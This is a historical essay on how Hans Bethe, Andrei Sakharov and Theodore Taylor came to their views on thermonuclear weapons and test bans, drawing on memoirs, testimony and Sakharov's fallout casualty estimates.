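Teller asked Bethe in October 1949 to come back to Los Alamos full-time, and Bethe refused. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he opposed building weapons of that size and doubted that anyone could build one. He made the moral case in *Scientific American* in April 1950. He told people who would rather lose their lives than their liberty that he agreed with them, but thought a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy both (quoted in Garwin and Gottfried, 2005, *Hans in War and Peace*). At about the same time, he visited Los Alamos and defended the committee's advice. In an essay written in 1954, he recalled meeting "almost universal hostility" there (Bethe, 1989, *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*).

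The Korean War began in June 1950, and Bethe joined the project that summer. He said he mainly wanted to "clinch the argument" that the bomb would not work, and he gave the same motive under oath in 1954, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He thought conclusive proof that the bomb was impossible would give the United States more security than any weapon, because it would apply to the Soviets as well.

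Hoping to prove the bomb impossible is a coherent reason for an opponent to work on it, but it does not explain why the war mattered. Bethe could have tried to prove this in October 1949, when he turned Teller down. Perhaps the war made him feel he ought to help, and the hope that the bomb would prove impossible let him do so without giving up his objection.

The hope was reasonable at the time. Teller's favoured design, the "classical Super", was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium that a nearby fission explosion would heat until it burned. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett checked the calculations that Teller's group had made in 1946 and found that they were wrong and that the design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium. That summer Fermi, who had called the weapon evil less than a year earlier, worked with Ulam, and they found further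 difficulties with the design.

But anyone trying to prove that a weapon cannot work has to learn a lot about how it might. When the situation changed in 1951, Bethe already knew the problem and the people working on it.

### The Teller-Ulam idea

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way around the problem, which was to use radiation from the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel instead of simply heating it. Their joint paper of March 9 contained half the idea, and Teller thought of the other half within a month. Bethe said the new concept surprised him about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939.

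Opinion shifted quickly. By early June everybody in the Los Alamos theoretical division was talking about the idea. The General Advisory Committee accepted it with little persuasion and went beyond the laboratory's recommendations on funding. Bethe quotes testimony that the committee would never have opposed the programme had this design been proposed in 1949. Bethe led the theoretical group on megaton weapons and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953. The first full test of the design, code-named Mike, succeeded on November 1, 1952.

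Bethe explained his decision in his 1954 testimony: "If thermonuclear weapons were possible, I felt that we should have that first". When Oppenheimer's lawyer asked whether he would have felt differently about the programme in 1949 if the idea had existed then, Bethe said he thought he might have.

The new design did not answer Bethe's moral argument. If a war with hydrogen bombs would destroy everything worth defending, learning how to make one work only made matters worse. In 1951 Bethe lost the hope that the bomb would prove impossible, which would have spared everyone the need to refuse to build it. The design also strengthened the race argument, the claim that one must build a dangerous technology because a rival will otherwise have it first. Once the bomb looked possible, Bethe and other former opponents felt they had to assume that Soviet physicists would find the same method, which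 gave them a new reason to hurry.

Bethe's writings leave room to doubt how much the race argument justified. In the 1954 essay he called the possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb the only valid argument for the American programme. But he also judged that the American position "would not be untenable" if the Soviets had built one and the United States had not. He thought Truman's announcement had left the Soviets no choice but to follow.

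In a secret 1952 history, Bethe argued that a Soviet programme based on what Klaus Fuchs had passed on would have run into the same failure as the American one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he also wrote that a series of "accidental" events had led to the successful design. If the discovery owed so much to luck, Bethe had less reason to expect a Soviet team to repeat it soon.

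Later evidence supports the race argument more than Bethe could have known. The Soviets had begun their own hydrogen bomb programme by 1949, as Herbert York, Livermore's first director, noted when he published Bethe's essay. Garwin and Gottfried cite Andrei Sakharov's memoirs as evidence that the Soviet authorities would never have considered an agreement not to build the bomb. American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them. But this evidence does not refute Bethe's judgement that the United States could have managed without the weapon.

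In his 1954 accounts, he also had reason to stress that the opponents had cooperated once the programme was sound. He wrote the essay to answer a book that gave Los Alamos no credit for the hydrogen bomb, and he testified in defence of Oppenheimer, whom the government accused of obstructing its development. His April 1950 article predates both accounts and is the best evidence that his moral objection was serious.

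### "Technically sweet"

In April 1954 Oppenheimer told a government security board that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. He also said he could not imagine the committee's 1949 report having the same tone if its members had known then what they knew by early 1951.

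His description fits Los Alamos in 1945, where most scientists put off the argument until after the test, and it fits the committee's behaviour in 1951. It is a poor fit for Chicago in 1945, and for 1949, when Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued about the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one. They opposed it even though they gave it a better than even chance of success.

Shortly before the "technically sweet" remark, Oppenheimer gave classified testimony that seems to contradict it. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he said the committee's objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made." If so, a better design should have done little to change the committee's advice.

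He partly reconciled the two statements. He said one could only speculate about whether the members would have taken the same view if they had known what they learned later. He explained that such judgements depend on how good the weapon is, what the enemy is likely to do and whether the step is inevitable anyway. On this account, the members sincerely disliked the bomb, but a good enough design could outweigh that dislike.

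Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb less firmly than the majority annex suggests. On October 21, 1949, he wrote to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and that the danger lay in relying on it to save the country and the peace. Nine days later he signed the annex's statement that nobody should ever produce it. At the hearing he said that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. He then conceded, in the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that the annex opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort.

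Oppenheimer had an obvious motive for giving the "technically sweet" explanation, because he was accused of holding back the hydrogen bomb and it helped his defence to say that a good design had won him over. His statement that feasibility had not been the issue did not help his defence, so it probably deserves more weight than the "technically sweet" explanation.

The change in 1951 had causes besides the appeal of the physics. Truman had already decided to pursue the bomb, American troops were fighting in Korea, and the committee now had to advise on how to build it rather than whether to. Bethe wrote that he could never understand how anyone felt enthusiastic about the project. He was sure that most of the scientists who joined it had heavy hearts, but they still did the work well.

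### The 1954 hearing

General Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges in December 1953. It listed his past Communist associations and accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's decision. Oppenheimer was by then only a consultant and could have left quietly. He answered on March 4, 1954, that he did not want to keep an advisory post if the government did not need his advice, but that he would not accept that he was unfit for public service (Oppenheimer, 1954, *Oppenheimer Replies*).

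The closed hearing began in April, with 40 listed witnesses. According to Breaking Energy, Oppenheimer admitted all but three of the charges, and the board concentrated on two of those three, including the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. Bethe testified that he had absolute faith in Oppenheimer's loyalty and that making unpopular suggestions could be an expression of loyalty. Teller also called Oppenheimer loyal, but said he would prefer the country's security to be in hands that he understood better and could trust. Teller later said in a Web of Stories interview that he regretted how he had answered.

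The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, and in June the Commission voted four to one to deny him clearance, ending his career as an adviser. The government had made his policy advice part of the case against him, but his advice in 1949 does not fully explain the decision. The Commission's majority said it attached no importance to his opinions in that debate, and cited defects of character and his associations. His own testimony had also hurt him because, as Time reported, it showed that he had lied repeatedly about important security matters.

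Many scientists saw the case as a threat to anyone who gave unwelcome advice. The Federation of American Scientists recorded their protests in June 1954, including a letter to the Commission from 214 scientists at Argonne National Laboratory. The council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers might be tempted to say what was "politically safe rather than technically valid." The historian Priscilla McMillan later judged that the hearing had undermined respect for independent scientific thinking when the country badly needed it.

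Showing that the hearing silenced anyone is much harder, because advisers who decide to keep quiet rarely leave a record of it. The 214 signatures show that some people were willing to object openly. The hearing also came too late to explain why physicists joined the project in 1950 and 1951, and it did not keep every critic out of government. Bethe had attacked the hydrogen bomb in print and testified for Oppenheimer, but within about three years he was advising the president. Unlike Oppenheimer, he had no damaging record of lying to security officers, and he had just spent more than a year helping to build the bomb.

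### Bethe as adviser and critic

President Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in 1957, and Bethe was one of its first members. He served until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. As a member, he urged the government to study whether a nuclear test ban was technically feasible and then to explore one with the Soviets. He chaired the interagency group that studied the question. Opponents of a ban objected to giving him a leading role in the 1958 Geneva talks, so he went only as an adviser to the American delegation.

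The original aim was to ban all tests above a few kilotons, including those underground. Teller and his associates then pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. Bethe doubted this, but after doing his own analysis he concluded that they were right in principle. In 1960 he complained that insisting on perfect security can leave a country less secure. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal and did little to slow the arms race.

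Bethe followed a similar path on missile defence. He spent years on the science committee's panel on strategic weapons, which concluded that an attacker could cheaply defeat any defence of cities with decoys and other tricks. When President Johnson moved towards deploying a system in 1967, Bethe decided to oppose it publicly. He and Richard Garwin submitted their 1968 article to a security review before publication. Bethe then testified before House and Senate committees and advised several senators in private.

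The article was one cause of what followed, but Von Hippel gives much of the credit to suburban residents who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Their protests got the attention of Congress, and Bethe and Garwin gave its members a technical case they could use. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The Nixon administration then decided to bargain the system away, and the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union, tightened in 1974, limited each side to 100 interceptors at a single site. In the 1980s Bethe also campaigned against the Strategic Defense Initiative.

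Bethe argued against the hydrogen bomb in 1950, helped to build it from 1951, and worked for limits on nuclear weapons from 1957 on, so his career has no single turning point. His view of the hydrogen bomb changed very little. In 1954 he called its development "a calamity", and in a 1983 text quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* he said it had been unnecessary and should not have happened. He judged the fission bomb differently. *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*, a 1995 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that he had no regrets about the Manhattan Project and believed it had saved many lives, most of them Japanese.

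He was less settled about his own part in the hydrogen bomb. He later said that if he had not worked on it, somebody else would have. This had seemed quite logical, he added, "but sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist."

In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop creating, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that individual scientists could still influence events "by withholding their skills." He had withheld his own in 1949 but gave that up within a year. In 1954 he had written that anyone engaged in a race must try to win it, and a weapons scientist who still believes that has a reason to reject his appeal.

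## What turned Andrei Sakharov, designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb?

Andrei Sakharov had been working on a Soviet hydrogen bomb for about nineteen months when Truman announced the American one in January 1950. He stayed at the Soviet weapons laboratory until 1968. Between 1958 and 1963 he pressed his government to limit nuclear testing, and in 1967 he urged it to hold off on building missile defences.

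Writers disagree about when Sakharov turned, and each date implies a different cause. *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) points to a November 1955 test that killed a soldier and a child. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* calls 1961 to 1963 the turning phase, because of his arguments with Nikita Khrushchev. *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)* (2015) gives 1967, and sakharov.space's *Chapter 4. The Turning Point* gives 1968.

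### A bomb for the balance of power

Sakharov twice turned down invitations to leave pure physics for secret work. In June 1948 the government put him in a hydrogen bomb group under his teacher Igor Tamm, and this time, he recalled, "nobody bothered to ask my consent" (quoted in sakharov.space's *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*). Within a few months he proposed the "layer cake", a fission bomb surrounded by alternating shells of fusion fuel and uranium. In 1950 he moved to Arzamas-16, which its staff called the Installation.

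In a 1974 autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, Sakharov wrote that while working on the bomb he had no doubt that a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for the balance of power in the world. He reasoned that if both sides had the bomb, neither would dare to attack. This is a version of the race argument, but it justifies building only until the two sides are roughly equal, after which another bomb adds little to anyone's safety. He thought most of the tests he later opposed were unnecessary for maintaining the balance.

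Sakharov objected to the Soviet state on moral grounds long before he objected to its bombs. In 1948 he refused to join the Communist Party and told a KGB general that he condemned the arrests of innocent people. At the Installation he saw prisoners pass his windows every morning under guard, on their way to build the town. But when Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife that he was thinking of the great man's humanity. He later explained that he had put so much into the cause that he needed "to create an illusory world" to justify himself.

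### Deaths at the test site

Shortly before the layer cake's first test in August 1953, the physicist Viktor Gavrilov pointed out that the fallout would spread far beyond the test site, which nobody had considered. The physicists used an American manual to work out where it would fall and found that thousands of people would have to leave their homes. The authorities moved them, and one official told an anxious Sakharov that such operations usually caused 20 or 30 deaths.

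The bomb yielded 400 kilotons. Sakharov drove towards the centre of the explosion afterwards and saw a burned, blinded eagle that could not get off the ground. The test also disturbed Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, according to a colleague's memory repeated in *Condensates in Quantum Chromodynamics*, a physicist's contribution to a centenary tribute to Kurchatov. The colleague recalled that Kurchatov came back deeply depressed and said, "What a terrible thing we have made."

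Early in 1954 Sakharov, Yakov Zeldovich and others arrived at a two-stage design similar to the one Teller and Ulam had found three years earlier. They tested it on November 22, 1955, at about half its intended strength, and it still yielded 1.6 megatons. The air was warmer high up than near the ground, which bent the shock wave back down and made it stronger than anyone had predicted. A trench collapsed on a group of soldiers and killed one of them. A shelter also collapsed, killing a two-year-old girl who was playing with blocks inside after the adults had left to look at the cloud.

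At the banquet that evening, Sakharov gave the first toast, wishing all their devices the same success, "but always over test sites and never over cities." Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, replied with a joke about an old man who prays for God to guide and harden him. The man's wife tells him to pray only for hardness, since she can do the guiding herself. Sakharov took Nedelin to mean that scientists should supply the weapon and let the Party and the army decide where to use it. He wrote in his memoirs that he had already known this abstractly, but that the ideas and emotions of that moment "completely altered my thinking."

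The change may not have been so complete. Sakharov had given the toast before he heard the reply, so the thought was already in his mind. Six weeks earlier, he had signed a letter from almost 300 scientists against Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who had suppressed genetics with Stalin's support. In the 1974 essay, where he describes how his views developed in the 1950s, he mentions neither the deaths nor the banquet. Secrecy may partly explain these omissions, though he did write there about a secret 1962 test.

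Sakharov's later conduct is stronger evidence that Nedelin's joke had not turned him against the work. He recalled that after a huge test in October 1961, six years after the banquet, he wanted a better way to deliver such a bomb and thought of a giant torpedo that could destroy a port. He dropped the idea, ashamed, when a rear admiral told him that sailors found such mass killing repugnant. According to the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, the idea was not Sakharov's and dates back to 1952, so his story is better evidence about his conscience than about Soviet naval plans.

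### Counting the victims of a clean bomb

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov for an article denouncing the American "clean bomb". Edward Teller had turned President Eisenhower against a test ban by promising bombs that would get nearly all their energy from fusion and produce almost no fallout. Sakharov's colleague O. I. Leipunskii had noticed that such bombs would still produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that living things take up along with the ordinary kind. Fusion, like fission, releases many neutrons, and nitrogen in the air turns into carbon-14 when it absorbs them. Half of the carbon-14 remains after about 5,700 years.

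In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) estimated the number of victims of the carbon-14 produced by a nuclear explosion. Cosmic rays constantly make carbon-14 too, and scientists had measured how fast they make it and how much of it living matter contains. If carbon from a bomb spreads in the same way, the dose depends only on how many atoms the bomb makes, so Sakharov did not need to trace the carbon through the air, the sea and living things.

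By this method, a megaton produces a total dose of 0.00075 roentgen (the unit then in use) per person worldwide over the millennia the carbon lasts. No one would live long enough to receive more than a small part of that total, which is less than a ten-thousandth of what Sakharov thought a person received from natural sources in a lifetime.

Sakharov then multiplied the dose by the number of people and by the risk. He assumed a future population of 30 billion, about ten times that of his own day. He put the risk at about three serious cases for every 10,000 people who receive one roentgen. One would be a hereditary disease, and the other two would be cancer, early death or similar harm. With some rounding, this gives 6,600 victims per megaton. He believed the nuclear powers had exploded about 50 megatons by then, which gives 330,000 victims.

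*The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) gives the same result as a yearly rate. The 50 megatons would at first cause about 40 serious health effects a year worldwide. That rate falls as the carbon-14 decays, so the total is the starting rate multiplied by the average life of a carbon-14 atom, about 8,200 years, which again gives roughly 330,000.

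Sakharov's calculation depends on there being no safe dose of radiation. He assumed that harm is proportional to dose, however small, because a single ionisation can, he reasoned, permanently change a gene. On that assumption, a tiny dose to billions of people does as much damage in total as a large dose to a few. He was cautious on some other points. For example, the effects on his list added up to six cases in 10,000 per roentgen, but he used three.

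Some accounts give his figure as 10,000 victims a megaton, which comes from the same paper. Fallout also contains strontium, which lodges in bone, and caesium, which irradiates people from outside. Both decay within a few generations, while the world's population is still relatively small, so Sakharov estimated that together they did about half as much harm as the carbon. Adding that half to the carbon's 6,600 gives about 10,000 a megaton, or 500,000 victims for the tests up to then.

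His estimate has held up surprisingly well, although some of what went into it has not. The nuclear powers exploded 440 megatons in the atmosphere before the last such test in 1980. Von Hippel compares Sakharov's figures for carbon-14 with estimates from a United Nations committee and the US National Academies, using the sievert, the modern unit of dose, which equals about 100 roentgens:

| | Sakharov, 1958 | Modern estimates |
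|---|---|---|
| Future world population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Cancers per 100 people who receive one sievert | 1–2 | 5–20 |
| Hereditary disease per 100 people who receive one sievert | 1 | 0.3–0.47, in the first generation |
| Serious health effects from all atmospheric tests | 3 million | 1.3–5.2 million |

Sakharov overestimated the population and underestimated the cancer risk, and the two errors roughly cancel out. His count of victims included serious illnesses as well as deaths, though writers often describe them all as deaths, and only about half the cancers in the modern estimate are fatal. Nobody will ever be able to distinguish these cases from the far larger number of cancers with other causes.

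Teller considered the same kind of doses and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), written with Albert Latter, he put the dose from testing at about a hundredth of what people received from other sources, such as cosmic rays and medical X-rays. He thought this dose shortened life by about two days, and that smoking a pack of cigarettes a day or having a sedentary job did a thousand times more damage. He asked whether it was not more humane to work for a better life for everyone than to insist on never endangering anyone.

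The two men's figures are closer than they look. If testing shortened the lives of the roughly three billion people then alive by two days each, the total loss was about 16 million years. Teller compared the average harm per person with ordinary risks, while Sakharov considered the total and asked who was responsible for it. He responded to the comparison with cosmic rays by saying that the tests added new victims to those who already died of natural causes. He also rejected a comparison with car accidents, because cars raise living standards and careless drivers can be held responsible for the harm they cause. He wrote that the moral problem of testing was that "the crime cannot be punished", since nobody could prove that radiation had caused a particular death, and that future generations were helpless.

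Someone can accept every number in Sakharov's paper and still side with Teller if they think testing prevents war. Sakharov thought ending the tests would make war less likely, but the paper contains almost no argument for this.

Publishing the paper took little courage, because Khrushchev had suspended Soviet tests in March 1958 and approved of an article that made American testing look bad. But Sakharov went beyond what Kurchatov had asked for. He counted the victims of Soviet bombs too, and he wrote that continued testing by anyone was incompatible with humanity and international law.

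### Objections through official channels

The United States and Britain went on testing, and Khrushchev decided to resume Soviet tests. In September 1958 Sakharov took Kurchatov a plan for avoiding them. His memoirs, in a page reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, list its five points: the Soviet Union should wait at least a year, redesign its new bombs so that it could deploy them untested, give up the rule that every bomb needs a test, invest in computers, and find ways to try out parts of a bomb without a full explosion. Kurchatov agreed and flew to Yalta to see Khrushchev, who refused. Sakharov admitted that the tests that followed were a great success and technically important. In 1958, at least, he was willing to give up something of military value to spare the victims.

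In July 1961, after a pause of nearly three years in testing, Khrushchev called the atomic scientists together and told them to prepare a new series of tests to back up his policy on Berlin. Sakharov passed him a note warning that new tests would undermine the talks on a ban and start another round of the arms race. At dinner Khrushchev said that Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave foreign policy to the specialists, and that he himself would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. *Responsibility of the Scientist*, on sakharov.space, gives the remark from Sakharov's memoirs. Sakharov had published much the same account in 1974, which makes it somewhat more trustworthy than the stories he first told late in life.

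According to the American Institute of Physics, Sakharov was the only person at the meeting who objected openly. He then went back to work, and on October 30, 1961, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, about 50 megatons, which his group had developed. By his own figure of 10,000 people per megaton, the bomb would harm half a million people.

Sakharov carried on partly because he trusted Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes in 1956 and freed many of his prisoners. Sakharov could also suppose that the leadership knew things about foreign policy that he did not.

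He lost that excuse in September 1962. The Installation and a rival laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, had produced nearly identical bombs, and the ministry planned to test both. Sakharov considered the second test technically useless and therefore criminal, and he spent weeks trying to stop it. When he telephoned the minister, Efim Slavsky, and threatened to resign, Slavsky replied, "We're not holding you by the throat." He then telephoned Khrushchev in Ashkhabad and begged him to intervene. The ministry moved the test to an earlier time without telling Sakharov, and by the time one of Khrushchev's advisers spoke to him, the bomber had already dropped the bomb. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept. He later said the episode had taught him probably the most terrible lesson of his life, that "you cannot sit on two chairs at once!"

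He did not resign. At a Kremlin banquet in 1962, according to the London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*, Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev hugged him in front of the assembled leadership. *Patriotic Work* describes him during his years at the Installation as "blindly and obsessively absorbed" in designing ever more lethal weapons. "Absorbed" is fair, but "blindly" hardly fits, because he had been telling his government how many people the tests would kill.

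His next attempt worked. Talks on a complete test ban had stalled because the two sides could not agree on how to check for underground explosions. In 1962 Sakharov took the ministry a friend's idea to ban tests everywhere except underground, which would stop the fallout and need no inspectors. Moscow had turned down a similar proposal from Eisenhower, but this time the leadership was interested. On August 5, 1963, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

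It is hard to say how much Sakharov contributed to the treaty. Von Hippel gives weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and to worldwide protests over fallout. In 1974 Sakharov claimed only that his initiative might have helped. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, but the three signatories had produced more than nine-tenths of the total yield, so the treaty ended most of the harm Sakharov had calculated.

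### The 1967 letter and the essay

After the treaty Sakharov stayed at the Installation for five more years, partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in a future crisis. He went back to pure physics and began to meet people outside the weapons world. In 1964 he attacked Lysenko's followers in a speech at the Academy of Sciences, which brought him into contact with the brothers Zhores and Roy Medvedev. Their uncensored manuscripts on Soviet biology and on Stalin's crimes affected him strongly. In December 1966 he joined a silent demonstration for political prisoners on Pushkin Square. The following February he wrote to Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, on behalf of four arrested dissidents. Slavsky called him "muddleheaded" as a politician, and the ministry took away one of his posts and cut his salary by nearly half.

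In July 1967 Sakharov again wrote to the leadership about weapons, in a secret nine-page letter with two technical appendices. The United States had proposed that both sides hold off on building missile defences, and he argued that the Soviet Union would gain from accepting because a race to build them would make nuclear war much more likely. The Sakharov Foundation's *SAKHAROV'S ADVICE ON ABM DEFENSE* adds that he would have allowed an exception for limited defences. He enclosed a ten-page article and asked to publish it in a Soviet newspaper to help American scientists restrain their own hawks, but the leadership refused.

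In the United States, Bethe and Garwin were able to publish their case against missile defence the next year. Sakharov had asked only to publish his, which he believed served Soviet interests, but he didn't get permission.

Early in 1968 he began *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*. In it he warned of nuclear war, famine and pollution, and demanded a full account of Stalin's crimes. He argued that the capitalist and socialist systems should converge, and that no country could be secure without freedom of thought. He did not hide the essay, and a secretary at the Installation who typed it gave a copy to the KGB.

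Sakharov gave the manuscript to Roy Medvedev to copy for samizdat, the underground circulation of typescripts, knowing that some copies might go abroad. A Dutch newspaper printed it on July 6, and The New York Times followed on July 22. In Time's *Sakharov*, an extract from his memoirs, he describes hearing the news on a foreign radio station and feeling profound satisfaction. He left the Installation the next day and never returned to his office. In August the government took him off secret work.

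### Which experience mattered most

Sakharov's fallout calculation explains his conduct from 1957 to 1963 well. He became an advocate when he worked out the harm, and he opposed the kind of test that caused it but was willing to let underground testing continue. But fallout doesn't explain why he continued his advocacy after 1963, because he stopped worrying about it once the treaty was in force.

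Sakharov's discovery that he had no control over his weapons explains more of what came later. He learned this from Nedelin's joke, the 1961 dinner and the 1962 test, and he wrote in 1974 that feeling powerless in 1962 had changed him a great deal. This explanation depends heavily on his own recollections, which he wrote after the break and which fit together neatly. Edward Geist, commenting on Wellerstein's article, said the published Soviet bomb documents had given him the impression that the memoirs are not always reliable. Powerlessness also cannot be the whole explanation, because Sakharov got much of what he wanted in 1963 and took that as a reason to stay.

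Sakharov's values may also have hardly changed. On this view, he kept the old-fashioned morality he had learned at home but gained new experience of weapons and the people who controlled them, and the refusal of 1967 was decisive. The best evidence is the letter itself, which survives in the archives. He wrote it without hindsight, and in it he still speaks as a technical expert devoted to "essential interests of Soviet policy". His refusal to join the Party in 1948 also fits, since it came before any fallout or quarrel with Khrushchev.

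This seems the most convincing explanation, though the refusal cannot have made Sakharov a dissident, because by July 1967 he had already stood on Pushkin Square and written to Brezhnev about the prisoners. It probably explains why he stopped writing privately to the leadership and wrote for everyone. Other things also pushed him that way, including the Prague Spring, the reform movement in Czechoslovakia. Time quotes him on the hopes it had raised while he was writing.

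Sakharov never gave up his original belief that a monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been dangerous, and he wanted to reduce arsenals by agreement. Science for Peace's *More on Sakharov* records that Evgeny Feinberg, a physicist who knew him, insisted it was "absolutely wrong" to see his politics as repentance for the bomb. Feinberg was sure that Sakharov would have taken the same political path if he had never worked on it. Sakharov himself wrote that his part in the bomb and his special knowledge of nuclear war had strengthened his feeling of responsibility. His work on the bomb also gave him a telephone line to Khrushchev and far more readers than he would otherwise have had.

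### Colleagues with the same facts

Zeldovich, who had worked out the two-stage bomb with Sakharov, and Yuli Khariton, the Installation's scientific director, were both well informed. Like Teller, most Soviet weapons scientists looked at the fallout figures and considered the tests practically safe.

Other Soviet weapons designers also urged the government to limit testing, so they count as converts too, at least on that issue. Kurchatov risked his standing with Khrushchev to argue for Sakharov's plan in 1958, and according to Sakharov he never regained Khrushchev's trust. Viktor Adamskii, a theoretical physicist at Arzamas-16, describes in *Dear Mr. Krushchev* how he and his colleagues worried about the medical dangers of fallout and tried to persuade the government to accept a ban on all tests except those underground. Sakharov was unusual because he later took his argument outside the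 government and extended it from weapons to the political system.

Khariton objected to that step. In June 1968 he invited Sakharov into his private railway carriage and told him that the head of the KGB wanted the essay withdrawn. Khariton read it overnight and called it awful. When Sakharov asked whether he meant the style, Khariton said he meant the content. Khariton may have disagreed with the essay, feared what it would do to the laboratory, or both. The Sakharov Foundation's *fifty seven years ago* describes Khariton as petrified when Sakharov read parts of it to him. Sakharov's wife Klavdia was also afraid, but she told her husband he had a right to say what he believed.

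Slavsky gave a fuller defence of staying, which Sakharov recalled in an account printed in Time. He argued that the country had needed a strong hand to rebuild after the war and break the American atomic monopoly, and that Sakharov had helped and had enjoyed the privileges that came with it. Peace, he said, was possible only if the Soviet Union was stronger than the capitalists. This went beyond parity, but many physicists shared a milder version of it. Lev Landau, whom Stalin had imprisoned and who later did some work on the hydrogen bomb, used to tell Feinberg in the 1960s that physicists had "saved the world from war." A scientist who believed that had no reason to feel he should make amends.

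Sakharov's position also mattered. He pointed out that he had no administrative duties and was not subject to Party discipline, which let him see a great deal while feeling like something of an outsider. His colleagues could read the same Western journals, in which American scientists criticised their own government, but Khariton had a laboratory to protect. Zeldovich was Jewish, and Soviet leaders had placed their hopes in Sakharov partly because he was not, so Zeldovich could probably count on less protection if he spoke out. This may be why he stayed silent.

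The protection was real. A driver in Dushanbe got three years in a labour camp for mailing a friend a copy of the essay, while Sakharov, who wrote it, went back to his old institute in Moscow to work on elementary particles. Adamskii was still at the weapons laboratory when he published his recollections in 1995.

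## Did seeing the arsenal and the war plans change designers' minds?

Bomb designers in the 1950s knew a few devices in detail but seldom knew how many bombs their government had, where it kept them or what it planned to hit. Three American weapons scientists, Theodore Taylor, George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, later learned this in government jobs, and all three came to argue for arms control or abolition. Shock at the facts may not fully explain the change, since other people saw the same facts and carried on, and Taylor had studied targets fifteen years before he changed his mind.

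### Taylor at Los Alamos

Taylor's first change of mind about the bomb was in its favour, as he told it to Richard Rhodes in a September 1992 interview. (The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which has the interview on its site, gives the year as 2022, but Taylor died in 2004.) While he was a student at Berkeley, he joined a call for all nuclear physicists to strike until the bombs were gone. He then failed two preliminary exams in a row and had to leave graduate school, newly married, in debt and with a child on the way. Robert Serber, the physicist he was working for, found him a job at Los Alamos, according to another part of the interview. Taylor started in November 1949, apparently about a year after the strike call. He needed work, and he did not mention learning anything new about the bomb between the strike call and the job.

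Taylor's confidence recovered within two months. Theorists at Los Alamos wandered in and out of each other's offices without much regard for rank, and Taylor, who had just failed his exams, could talk over his ideas with Enrico Fermi, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe. Money was never short. He liked to push a design to its limit, for example by asking how thin he could make the layer of metal that held the exploding core together. He compared the first second of a nuclear explosion to the cocaine rush he had heard people describe.

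Designers often had an idea first and looked for a use afterwards. Taylor imagined one proposing a bomb that could bury itself 300 feet deep before it exploded. Somebody would suggest that it might destroy submarine bases, and soon the Air Force would want it. He thought that in the 1950s designers drove the arms race more than presidents or generals did, because they kept warning that the Soviets might get each new weapon first. When Rhodes asked whether the designers believed this, Taylor said he never had to make the argument himself but understood that somebody had to keep making it.

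In the autumn of 1950 Taylor and a colleague spent about six weeks in Washington. Pentagon briefers told them that the Soviet army could take Europe in six weeks. Taylor then worked in an office of naval intelligence, where he drew circles around targets such as Moscow and Baku to show how far out a 500-kiloton bomb would do moderate, severe and massive damage. On November 15, while his wife was giving birth to their second daughter, he sat in a hotel bar, drinking beer and drawing circles. He told Rhodes that he hated himself for not being there with his wife, but did not say that the circles troubled him at the time. Soon afterwards he was working out how to use the same kind of bomb on 500,000 Chinese troops north of the Korean border.

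Taylor had seen some of the targeting in 1950, and he went home to build the bomb. He had also thought about what nuclear war would do to his family. He worked on civil defence at Los Alamos, where he helped float balloons above the laboratory to find how high a bomb could explode before people in the canyon would be in its line of sight. He terrified his children by telling them at the kitchen table what a bomb over the town might do.

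His work kept him away from the bombs themselves. He told Rhodes, in a part of the interview that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also published, that he did it all in meetings or at a desk with a calculator. He never held plutonium and seldom saw a finished weapon. His wife disliked the work, but the couple treated it as a family secret that nobody discussed. Only his mother's letters made him defend it. Everyone else, from the president to the press, seemed to be encouraging him.

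### A few weeks in late 1965

Taylor left Los Alamos for General Atomic, a private company, partly because he wanted to publish and nobody outside could read his best work. In 1964 he took a pay cut from $40,000 to $25,000 to become a deputy director of the Defense Atomic Support Agency, a Pentagon office that dealt with nuclear weapons. He said that late in 1965 he went from "yes" to "no" on bombs within a few weeks.

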